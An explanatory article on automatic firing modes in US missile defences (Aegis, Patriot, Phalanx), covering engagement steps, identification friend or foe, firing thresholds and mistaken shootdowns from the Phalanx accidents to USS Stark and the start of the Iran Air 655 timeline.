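# Automatic firing modes in missile defence and their record of mistaken shootdowns

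## Why missile defences can fire without a human order

Missile defences use radars, computers and weapons to shoot down missiles, aircraft and drones before they reach a ship, base or city. Several have an automatic mode, in which the system fires on any object that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. The best-known American examples are Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers; Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system; and Phalanx, a short-range, radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence. Automatic modes exist because an attack can bring too many missiles, too quickly, for a crew to judge each one. But friendly warplanes and airliners fly through the same sky, and missile defences have shot down both. In some of the most famous cases, including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a person gave the order to fire.

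According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), the United States first sought to speed up air defence with machines because of the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and then because of the fear of atomic bombers. In the late 1950s a network called SAGE began to collect radar reports from around the edge of the continental United States and show its operators which defences could reach each intruder, but the operators still gave the orders. By the 1980s the Army had Patriot and the Navy had Aegis, both with automatic modes for raids large enough to overwhelm their operators.

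### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the act of firing on a target, from the decision to fire to the intercept. It is the last part of a longer process that the military calls the "detect-to-engage sequence" or "kill chain". A contact flying low over the sea toward a ship would pass through the sequence as follows.

First the radar detects an echo. The computer links that echo to later ones to build a track, the system's record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned label. (On an Aegis ship, the software merges data from several sensors into a single track file, according to Watermolen (2025) in *The shield of the fleet*, a US Navy article.) Next comes classification, which means deciding what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification means deciding whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A person or the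 system then decides whether to fire, within the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. If the decision is to fire, the launcher fires an interceptor, and the crew and the radar assess the result. If the target is still coming, the person or system has to decide again, with less time.

In semi-automatic mode, a missile defence system recommends a shot but does not fire until a person approves it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains this difference for Patriot, which Hawley studied for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist, much of that time for the US Army. Both modes can use the same radar and the same software to label tracks, and in both the operator can still abort a missile in flight. But in automatic mode, the system will fire if the operator hesitates.

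When a label is enough to release a missile, the earlier steps matter more, because a wrong label can launch one at the wrong aircraft. People also exercise their judgement earlier, when they set the criteria and turn the mode on. As Work explains, a person chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target itself after a person activates it. Crews' control over that selection varies a good deal between systems. Aegis crews load if-then rules beforehand, while Patriot's automatic mode is closer to a single switch.

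Writers usually describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each shot, while a human on the loop watches and can veto. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses different terms. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if its design lets the operator step in and end an engagement, as with Patriot or Aegis in automatic mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the two sets of terms correspond only roughly. It also reports that in 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

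No American rule requires a human to stay in the loop, as Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), though officials often cite one. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that could cover a supervisor with a veto. It also exempts some weapons from the special senior review required for other autonomous weapons, including operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships or staffed bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks", so long as they select equipment as their targets. A saturation attack has more simultaneous threats than the defenders can handle one by one.

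### How much time a crew has

For a ship the limit is often plain geometry. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. From a height *h* the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The air bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating *R* as a third larger than it is. The same reasoning applies to the target's height, and the two distances add up:

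radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres.

If the antenna stands 16 metres above the water and the missile flies 4 metres above it, the horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 km, away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 82 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 27 seconds.

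If one person had to approve every shot and took 10 seconds each time to find the track on the screen, check its height, speed and label, and press the button, that person could approve eight shots against the slower missiles before the first one hit, but only two against the faster ones. The real numbers would be lower, because the radar needs time to get a firm track after a missile clears the horizon and interceptors need time to reach their targets.

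The second half of the table uses less generous assumptions. Detecting the missile and building a track takes 10 seconds, the last interception must happen at least 3 km from the ship, and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, so it needs about 3 seconds to fly those 3 km. All of these figures are illustrative and describe no particular ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
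|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 82 s | 27 s |
| Approvals at 10 s each, nothing subtracted | 8 | 2 |
| Time from horizon to the 3 km mark | 72 s | 24 s |
| Left after tracking and interceptor flight | 59 s | 11 s |
| Approvals at 10 s each | 5 | 1 |

If eight of the slower missiles crossed the horizon together, three would meet no interceptor, even if every shot the operator approved hit its target. A crew can improve on this by splitting the screen among several people or approving a group of tracks at once, and an aircraft or another ship may give warning from beyond the horizon. Still, a navy would understandably want the option of handing the decision to the system. Watermolen's article describes Aegis as a system that compresses the whole sequence "into seconds".

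Ballistic missiles come down from above, so the horizon matters less, but their speed still leaves defenders little time to respond. Hawley, though not enthusiastic about automatic firing, considers these engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly.

By contrast, an airliner at 10,000 metres is above the horizon of the same 16-metre antenna from about 428 km away, though a real radar may not reach that far. At 250 metres per second, it would take nearly half an hour to cover that distance. Operators may therefore have time to look carefully at an airliner, the aircraft that most needs it, at least while it is cruising high and nobody has mistaken it for something faster.

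### Friend, foe or no answer

Time matters more because an ordinary radar echo does not show whose aircraft it is. In the Second World War, Britain's Chain Home radars could detect approaching aircraft but could not tell the Royal Air Force's from the Luftwaffe's, according to European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022). Britain therefore equipped each of its aircraft with a device that detected the radar pulse and sent back a coded reply. This system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), still works on the same principle.

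A modern interrogator commonly sends its coded question at 1030 MHz, and the aircraft's transponder replies at 1090 MHz. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* lists the kinds of question, called modes. Military and commercial aircraft share Mode 3, which serves air traffic control, and Mode C reports altitude. In the unencrypted modes, the pilot enters the controller's assigned code by hand, so an entry error can produce the wrong reply. Only military aircraft use Mode 4, which is encrypted. Its successor, Mode 5, has stronger encryption and corrects known shortcomings of Mode 4, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E.

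A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because aircraft that pose no threat can fail to reply for many reasons. The transponder may be broken or hold the wrong code, or the interrogator may be faulty. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) explains that pilots sometimes switch their transponders off because an enemy could be listening for the replies. Airliners have no equipment for answering encrypted military interrogations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) notes that many small drones have no IFF, including friendly ones that look much like the enemy's.

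An aircraft that fails to answer can still be more likely to be friendly than hostile, even when almost all friendly aircraft reply. In an invented example, 200 friendly aircraft and two hostile ones pass a battery in a day. If 4 per cent of the friendly aircraft and both hostile ones fail to answer, eight of the ten silent aircraft are friendly. That share rises as hostile aircraft become rarer.

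The US military knew before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Mode 4 could fail. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) calls Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly forces, and covers what commanders should do when it is not working normally. Its suggestions include changing the rules of engagement, relying more on data links and using different engagement zones. Breaking Defense reports the principle that a shooter needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile", meaning separate evidence that the aircraft is an enemy. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* describes a final check added in Mode 5, a "lethal interrogation" just before firing, which can draw a reply even from a transponder in standby. This should help identify a friendly aircraft whose transponder is in standby, but not one whose transponder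 is dead, and not an airliner.

IFF helps a crew determine whose an object is, but the crew may already be wrong about what the object is. That is a classification error, as when the system labels a friendly jet a missile. In an identification error, the crew knows the object is an aircraft but takes a friendly or neutral one for an enemy. Official usage blurs this distinction. The Joint Chiefs' guidance, for instance, defines identification as finding out whether a contact is friendly or hostile, then calls the result a "classification".

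The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A computer classifies a track largely by how it moves, so a fast jet in a steep descent may look like a missile, and a better transponder would not change that. Nobody expects a missile to answer an IFF query, so once an aircraft has been misclassified as a missile, its silence may look normal. In one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself.

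### Two ways to be wrong

A missile defence can fail to fire at a real threat, or it can fire at something that is not a threat. The US directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the force still carries out its mission. It explicitly rules out eliminating them by never firing.

How sure a crew should be before firing depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real threat, *M* the loss if the crew fails to fire at a threat, and *W* the loss if it fires wrongly. Assume that every interceptor hits and every threat left alone does its damage. Firing then has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). If the two losses are equal, the crew should fire when a threat is more likely than not. If a commander counts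 a missile hit on the ship as nine times worse than the loss of a friendly jet, the threshold drops to 10 per cent, and nine in ten of the tracks that only just pass it are harmless. Operators don't do this calculation at the console, but whoever sets the criteria for an automatic mode chooses a threshold of this sort in advance for every track that will meet them.

The choice of mode affects the same trade-off. Automatic firing removes the wait for approval, so fewer real missiles should get through. It also removes the pause in which a late IFF reply might arrive, or someone might remember that a friendly flight was due back. Semi-automatic firing keeps that pause, but the delay may let more missiles through in a large raid. Crews also influence the trade-off in either mode. Hawley warns about operators who trust the automation too much and let its mistakes through, and about those who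 trust it too little and hold it back during a saturation attack until the attack overwhelms them.

The trade-off is not fixed, because better information can reduce both errors at once, and Work expects automation to supply it. He cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and that people made most of the misidentifications. This shows that human approval does not always prevent mistakes, but it is weak evidence about missile defence, since the Taliban had no air force and the targets were mostly people and vehicles on the ground. Work also accepts that autonomous weapons carry a higher risk of unintended engagements than semi-autonomous ones, because they select their own targets.

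Fratricide means firing on one's own or allied forces. Shooting down a neutral airliner is therefore not fratricide in the strict sense, though people often group the two together. "Mistaken shootdown" covers both, and the cases that follow include examples of each. A friendly pilot can carry an encrypted transponder and fly routes agreed with the air defenders, while an airline crew can do neither and may not know that anyone is deciding whether to fire.

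## Aegis and Phalanx: how ship crews set automatic firing

During the Cold War, the US Navy expected the Soviet Union to attack its aircraft carriers with many anti-ship missiles, fired from warships and long-range bombers. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the ballistic missile defence side of Aegis, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the missiles would arrive almost simultaneously. He said the Navy knew from several failures in live firings that the defences it had built in the 1950s and 1960s could not stop them.

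Just after the Second World War, crews coordinated a ship's separate weapons and sensors by hand. Young's *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (1992) explains that radar-directed weapons ended this practice in air defence, because only a computer could do the constant calculation needed to coordinate a radar and a missile. A Navy study group set out the requirements for a better system in 1965, and the project was named Aegis in 1969. The first radar was installed on a test ship in 1973, and the first Aegis cruiser entered service in 1983. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a single automated system that runs "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

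In a January 1973 briefing, Wayne Meyer, the officer who led the project, listed reaction time among its main requirements, along with firepower, reliability, wide coverage, and the ability to work through bad weather and jamming. Druggan told CSIS that the need for fast reactions leads to automation. Delays of milliseconds matter, he said, and a target has always moved from where the screen shows it.

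Ships were also meant to shoot down aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* describes a layered defence in which the ship's missiles first try to destroy enemy planes 40 to 60 miles away, before they can fire. Aegis crews therefore needed rules for aircraft as well as missiles, in airspace where the carrier's own planes were coming and going. The fleet already had trouble avoiding friendly forces. In exercises in the years before Aegis entered service, crews still carried out many simulated engagements of friendly forces, and the older ships shared their tracks too slowly and inaccurately.

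### Doctrine statements

The Navy calls the if-then rules that an Aegis crew loads in advance "doctrine statements". According to *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, operators use these statements to control three of the system's main computer programs, which run the radar, the command and decision functions, and the weapons. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes people inserting the rules by hand "to adjust and select" the system's automated reactions.

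The conditions can include a track's speed, height, range, bearing and identity. The Navy does not publish the values that its ships use, but an invented statement is enough to show the logic:

*If a track is heading for the ship, is lower than 300 metres, is faster than 240 metres per second, is nearer than 30 kilometres, lies on a bearing between 040 and 120 degrees, and does not have the label "friendly", engage it.*

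Suppose the crew has let the system act on this statement without approval, and three tracks come in from the east: a sea-skimming missile, an airliner, and a fighter returning to its carrier with a dead transponder.

| | Missile | Airliner | Returning fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the ship | yes | yes | yes |
| Height | 5 m | 10,000 m | 150 m |
| Speed | 290 m/s | 250 m/s | 260 m/s |
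| Range | 24 km | 28 km | 28 km |
| Bearing | 080° | 095° | 100° |
| Label | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Result | fire | hold | fire |

The system fires on the fighter, which meets every condition, but not on the airliner, which meets all but the height condition. The fault lies in the rule, which treats a low, fast aircraft that does not reply as an enemy. The system has not malfunctioned, since the radar has measured the fighter correctly and "unknown" is a fair label for it.

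The crew has a chance to catch this mistake. By the horizon formula, an antenna 16 metres above the water could first detect an aircraft at an altitude of 150 metres from about 67 km away. The fighter would take about 140 seconds to fly from there to the 30 km line, during which someone could radio it or label it friendly by hand. The missile stays below the horizon until it is about 26 km away, already inside the line, so the system can fire as soon as it has a firm track. A well-chosen range limit can therefore give people time to consider aircraft without delaying shots at sea-skimming missiles.

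A crew could also rewrite the rule to spare the fighter, but each change has a drawback. Lowering the height limit to 50 metres would exclude the fighter, but also any missile that approached at 100 metres. Druggan told CSIS that the first missiles the Navy worried about dived from high altitude, and that sea-skimming and then supersonic sea-skimming missiles appeared later. A crew that feared diving missiles would need another statement for high tracks, which might also cover the airliner. Raising the minimum speed to 270 metres per second would let slower missiles through. The crew could also exempt a corridor for returning aircraft, which works as long as the pilots keep to it and no missile flies down it.

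Perhaps the most natural change is to require the label "hostile" instead of the absence of "friendly". How much protection this gives depends on where the label comes from. Aegis has doctrine for identification as well as for weapons, as Druggan explained, and also for what appears on the screens. If an identification rule automatically labelled any fast, low, silent track "hostile", the fighter would be in as much danger as before, because one rule would assign the label and another would trigger firing on it. A person who saw "hostile" on the display might also assume that somebody had carefully assessed the track.

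The problem of labels is worse for aircraft at high altitude. A bomber and an airliner at 10,000 metres may have the same speed and course, so a firing rule can distinguish them only by identity. Druggan gave two examples of clues that could help. Two aircraft flying close together far from any airport are probably military, and so is one that turns hard, since an airliner's wings would probably come off. He would like software to point out such clues to overloaded operators. The clues would help them tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but not friendly fighters from enemy ones.

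All these conditions also depend on what the radar can measure, which varies with the weather. In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, Filipoff discusses 20 Navy live-fire exercises in which the range at which the Aegis radar got a firm track varied by a factor of as much as three or four with atmospheric conditions. Layers of humid air can bend radar energy over the horizon, leave gaps in which targets disappear, create false contacts, or make a target seem to change direction. If a missile approaches at 900 metres per second, a ship has about 27 seconds to respond on a day when it gets a firm track at 24 km, but only about 9 seconds on a day when it gets one at 8 km. The rule's 30 km limit doesn't change either time, because both ranges are already inside it.

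### Who writes the rules

People outside the ship's crew also help write the rules. After missiles threatened American warships in the Red Sea in 2016, the Navy's centre for surface-ship tactics revised the doctrine for Aegis and its radar, because local conditions had affected the systems in ways nobody had seen in a real engagement. According to Filipoff, the Navy's best knowledge had come from simulations and exercises off Virginia and southern California. The centre then sent teams with recommended combat-system settings to every ship that had deployed or was about to.

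A crew may therefore start from settings that specialists ashore have worked out, then adapt them to the place and the expected attack. Operators enter and activate the statements. The captain is responsible for the result, and Druggan told CSIS that this covers any weapon that leaves the ship. "We can't blame the algorithm for a mishap", he said. The captain shares the work with the air defence officers and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons from the operations room and may act for the captain. They watch a large shared display, partly so that the ship does not depend on one person noticing a problem.

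This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible for a bad shot, but less clear how well the captain can foresee one. A captain can read the statement above in a few seconds and approve of every condition without thinking of the fighter. When several statements are active at once, some assigning labels and others acting on those labels, their combined effects are harder to see, and the crew has to work them out before the attack.

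### From manual to Auto-Special

Doctrine statements do not have to end in automatic fire. Druggan described four grades of automation to CSIS. In manual, people do everything. In semi-auto, the system suggests an action and a person decides. In auto, the system carries out the engagement up to the final button press, and in some cases it can do that too. The fourth grade, usually called Auto-Special, is fully automatic, and Druggan said crews use it only in certain situations.

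In Auto, the crew can choose whether a person must give final approval before firing, so a report that an Aegis ship was "in auto" is not enough to establish that a computer decided to fire. Auto-Special is the closest to automatic mode as defined earlier.

Even then, the crew has to allow firing. Druggan mentioned a "fire integrity switch", which watchstanders set to firing or nonfiring, and called it a precondition for any automated response. At nonfiring, no missile can launch, regardless of the doctrine statements. When friendly aircraft pass, the crew can therefore leave its rules loaded instead of cancelling each one.

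Keeping the switch at nonfiring delays the crew's response if an attack begins. In the first section's example, the crew had 11 seconds to spare against a missile travelling at 900 metres per second. Taking five seconds to hear an order and turn the switch would use almost half of that time. A crew that expected an attack at any moment would want the switch already at firing, the setting that protects friendly aircraft least.

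The Navy has other barriers to firing in quieter times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a copy of a Navy training slide, describes a state in which the firing devices are in place and the fire control system may be in "auto track/auto engage at command discretion". This state is meant for firing exercises, or for when a higher commander orders it. Operators must still take further steps before any gun or missile can fire, so a ship can have an automatic setting on without being ready to shoot.

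Once the ship is ready, a person can still veto an engagement, which the Navy calls command by negation. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, told The War Zone in *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that the system could in theory run fully autonomously and that crews choose how far to trust it. Newer software gives operators probabilities or reasons for its choices, which they can use if they want to object. But Calabrese also said events move so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop".

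Those two remarks are hard to reconcile for the fastest attacks, because an operator with no time to approve a shot is unlikely to have time to read the reasons for it and object. The veto is more useful against slower tracks, such as the returning fighter, where the crew has a minute or two. Calabrese, whose company sells automation, expects crews to rely on it more as attacks become more complex. Druggan also welcomes more automation but insists that the people who fight the ship should have a say in how far it goes. Work points out that a quick return to human control is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace, but someone must first notice that they are there.

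### How Phalanx picks a target

Phalanx, a ship's last defence, has a much simpler job than Aegis. It is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun mounted together with its own radars. According to the Los Angeles Times, it engages at about a mile from the ship and fires 3,000 rounds a minute. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that mile in a little over five seconds, and one at 900 metres per second takes less than two. The gun can begin tracking farther out, but an operator who needed 10 seconds to approve the shot would be too late.

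The gun selects targets by their motion. In simplified form, its computer tests whether a contact is getting closer, whether its speed falls between a lower and an upper limit, and whether it could hit the ship. The last test is partly geometry. If a contact at distance *R* flies straight on a course that is *θ* degrees off the direct line to the ship, it will pass at a distance of about

*d* = *R* × sin *θ*.

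A contact 2 km away and 5 degrees off the line would pass 174 metres from the gun. A missile could still turn and cover that gap, so a useful test has to accept some contacts that are not heading exactly for the ship. A friendly jet that flies low over the ship can fall within the same margin. (These numbers are illustrative, and the real criteria are more detailed.)

An aircraft's motion does not show who owns it or whether it carries people. Phalanx itself does not send IFF queries, so it cannot distinguish a friendly jet with a working transponder from a similar contact without one. The ship's other sensors may have already identified the jet, but that helps only if the crew or the combat system stops the gun from firing. An Aegis crew can include "not friendly" as a condition in a rule. With Phalanx on its own, the crew has to keep friendly aircraft away or take the gun out of automatic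 mode.

The gun has three relevant settings. In standby, it is powered but does not engage. In manual, it finds and tracks a target but fires only on an operator's order. The third setting is automatic, which crews often call auto-engage. The captain, or an officer with the captain's authority, decides when to use automatic, usually when an attack seems close, and an operator at a control panel makes the switch. In 1991, for example, the crew of the battleship USS Missouri switched its four guns from standby to auto-engage as an Iraqi missile approached, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

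Waiting for that moment is also risky, because if the crew does not recognise the attack, they will not change the setting and the gun will not fire. This happened aboard the frigate USS Stark in 1987.

### The Phalanx accidents of 1989 to 1996

Lists of Phalanx accidents usually include three from these years. Only the last brought down an aircraft. The 1991 accident is the only one in which the gun was clearly firing automatically.

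In October 1989, the amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The Navy said that objects fired from El Paso's Phalanx struck two people aboard Iwo Jima. Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, Iwo Jima's navigator, died, and the other sailor survived. In its first announcement, as the press reported it, the Navy did not give the gun's setting or identify a mistake by its crew. The death shows how dangerous the gun can be to a nearby ship, but without those details it is not evidence about automatic firing.

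The second accident happened during the Gulf War, in February 1991. Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* records that flares and chaff (a cloud of reflective strips that gives a missile's radar a false target) confused the missile, which crossed close behind the battleship before the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. Missouri's Phalanxes did not fire, although they were in auto-engage. The gun of the frigate USS Jarrett did not fire either, because the ship was too far from the missile.

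Later, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and mistakenly warned that a missile was probably coming. Missouri released chaff, which drifted between it and Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in auto-engage, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its 20 mm rounds hit Missouri, according to The War Zone. In a statement released months after the war, the Navy described the damage as "superficial".

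People made the first mistake, about the smoke, and had chosen the automatic setting. But this was still an automatic engagement, because the gun selected the chaff as its target and no one approved it. The gun also mistook a decoy for a missile, which is an error of classification rather than identity. Chaff drifts with the wind and should have failed a simple speed test, so the simplified criteria above evidently do not capture everything the real gun does.

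The line of fire was also a problem, because rounds that miss a cloud of chaff keep going, and Missouri was on the other side. A person at the trigger might have thought of that, though at 50 rounds a second even a one-second burst would have been enough to hit the ship. The automatic setting was a reasonable precaution against a missile and might have saved Jarrett if the alarm had been real, but it was a poor choice with a friendly ship in the line of fire.

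On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri mistakenly shot down an American A-6E Intruder with its Phalanx. The jet was towing a target for the gun to shoot at, flying at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet as it passed and then engage the target behind it. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

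A Japanese navy official initially suggested that a mechanical problem might have caused the shootdown, and Japan and the United States halted live firing by the ships, according to an Associated Press report in The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Japan's naval chief later rejected that explanation and attributed the shootdown to a crew error, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues*. In October, the Japanese Defense Agency published its finding that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The investigators also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

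A person therefore decided to fire, and did so too early. How much too early depends on the length of the tow cable, which is disputed. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, a gap of about 23 seconds at 340 knots. A Japanese official said that the cable was 100 metres long, which would make the gap little more than half a second. A short wait would have put the jet well clear if the cable was long, but would hardly have helped if it was short. In that case, the crew would have had to make sure that the gun was tracking the right object.

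The published finding does not establish whether the gun was in manual or automatic mode. If it was in manual, the officer approved a shot while the gun was tracking the wrong object. If it was in automatic, the order allowed the gun to select a target, and the jet came first. In either mode, the jet could easily have met the gun's criteria because it was low, fast and coming toward the ship. The target had radar-reflecting material to help the gun lock on, but the jet was towing it at the same speed, so its motion did not distinguish it as the object to shoot.

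The Navy has since added infrared and video cameras that point where the gun points. The War Zone notes that they help crews recognise friendly aircraft. On a clear afternoon like the one in 1996, an officer who looked at the camera picture before giving the order could probably have told an Intruder from a six-foot target.

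## USS Stark and Iran Air 655: two failures in the Persian Gulf, 1987–1988

During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the United States sent warships to protect shipping. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit one of these warships, the frigate USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Stark's officers gave no order to fire, and the crew never fired a weapon. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its captain's order, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. In both cases, people made the decision about whether to fire.

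### Why USS Stark did not fire

Stark was on patrol in international waters when an Iraqi Mirage F-1 flew south over the Gulf. An American radar aircraft was already following it. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed what happened next in an investigation that the U.S. Navy (2018) released with his opinions blacked out. At about 8:15 pm the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on the jet. Stark's own radar detected it at 8:58 pm, about 70 nautical miles away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km, and "miles" below means nautical miles.)

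At 9:03 a radar operator asked for permission to radio the standard warning. The tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, answered "No, wait". Two minutes later the jet turned toward the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The pilot fired one missile at 9:07 and another at 9:08, and both hit the ship at 9:09.

Brindel said soon afterwards that the ship's Phalanx gun had been in manual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. But Sharp found that it was in standby throughout the attack, so it could not have engaged anything. The sailor who operated it had gone to the toilet at about 8:50. The weapons control officer's post was empty too, and when Moncrief finally sent an ensign to fill it, the ship's second-in-command, who had come in to discuss administrative matters, was sitting in the chair. A lookout saw the first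 launch as a bright light on the horizon and reported it as another vessel. When he later called "missile inbound", the message did not reach Moncrief.

Automatic mode might have saved the ship, but this is far from certain. The missiles came from about 30 degrees off the bow, near the limit of the gun's arc, and Stark never turned to give it a clear shot. The gun had also sometimes been failing one of its tests because of a wrongly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for practice since 22 March. But automatic mode would have put the Iraqi jet at little risk if the jet had been harmless, because the crew expected it to pass four miles away and Phalanx engages at about one mile.

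The crew were relaxed partly because they had seen so many flights like this one. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi anti-ship missions in the previous nine months, and Iraqi jets passed American ships every day. Iraq was "practically an ally", and shooting down one of its aircraft would have been a serious embarrassment. The crew also took the jet's radar signal for a search signal rather than a targeting one, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Still, briefers had warned Stark's officers that an indiscriminate attack, like the one that followed, was a significant danger. Iraq later said its pilot thought he was firing at an Iranian ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*.

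Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach differently. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself, turned the ship side-on, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned toward them. None of these steps required firing, so Stark's officers had options besides shooting at a friendly aircraft or waiting. Sharp concluded that Stark could have defended itself without taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel and Moncrief resigned from the Navy without courts-martial.

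### What changed in the Gulf

After the attack on the USS Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. The new rules stressed that ships did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them, and that captains had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes them this way in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes case.

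Captains already had much of this authority. The orders in force when the missiles hit Stark included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", which was still there in 1988. The greater change was that captains now expected a larger loss if they failed to fire at a real threat. This lowered the threshold described earlier, so a captain would fire on weaker evidence.

In a September 1987 notice to airlines, the United States also asked aircraft in the region to listen on the distress frequencies and warned that failing to answer could put them at risk. Few airlines changed their routes.

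Another order required crews to label any track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy" at first. Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian side of the Strait of Hormuz, was a joint civil and military airport. Its schedule for 3 July listed ten civilian flights, but some shared a flight number and departure time and were probably legs of one journey, which would mean about six take-offs. In the eight days before, Iran had flown one F-14 patrol a day from the same runways, and in early June pairs of fighters had flown about two patrols a day. On these numbers, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner than a fighter, but operators had to start by assuming it was an enemy.

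The odds that an aircraft was hostile could change during a battle. On 18 April 1988, while American and Iranian ships were fighting, Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, and USS Wainwright damaged one that ignored the ship's warnings. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 to the Bandar Abbas airport, and American intelligence warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

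### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

That morning the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported Iranian gunboats near merchant ships in the strait. Vincennes sent its helicopter to watch them, and at 9:45, Iranian time, the crew reported that one of the boats had fired at them. The captain of Vincennes, Will Rogers, headed for the boats at high speed with Montgomery. His superiors gave permission to fire, and both ships opened fire at 10:13.

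Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The control tower did not tell the pilot about the fight. The distances and altitudes below come from the Aegis data tapes and the recorded warnings that matched them.

| Time | Distance from Vincennes | Recorded height | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 ft | Radar detects the airliner; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
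| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 ft | Vincennes sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | A petty officer reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; the first warning goes out on the civil distress frequency |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 ft | Rogers's air-warfare adviser tells the regional commander that Vincennes will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
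| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 ft | Rogers decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | Another ship, USS Sides, sends the last civil warning; reports of a descent follow |
| 10:24:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first of two missiles leaves the launcher |
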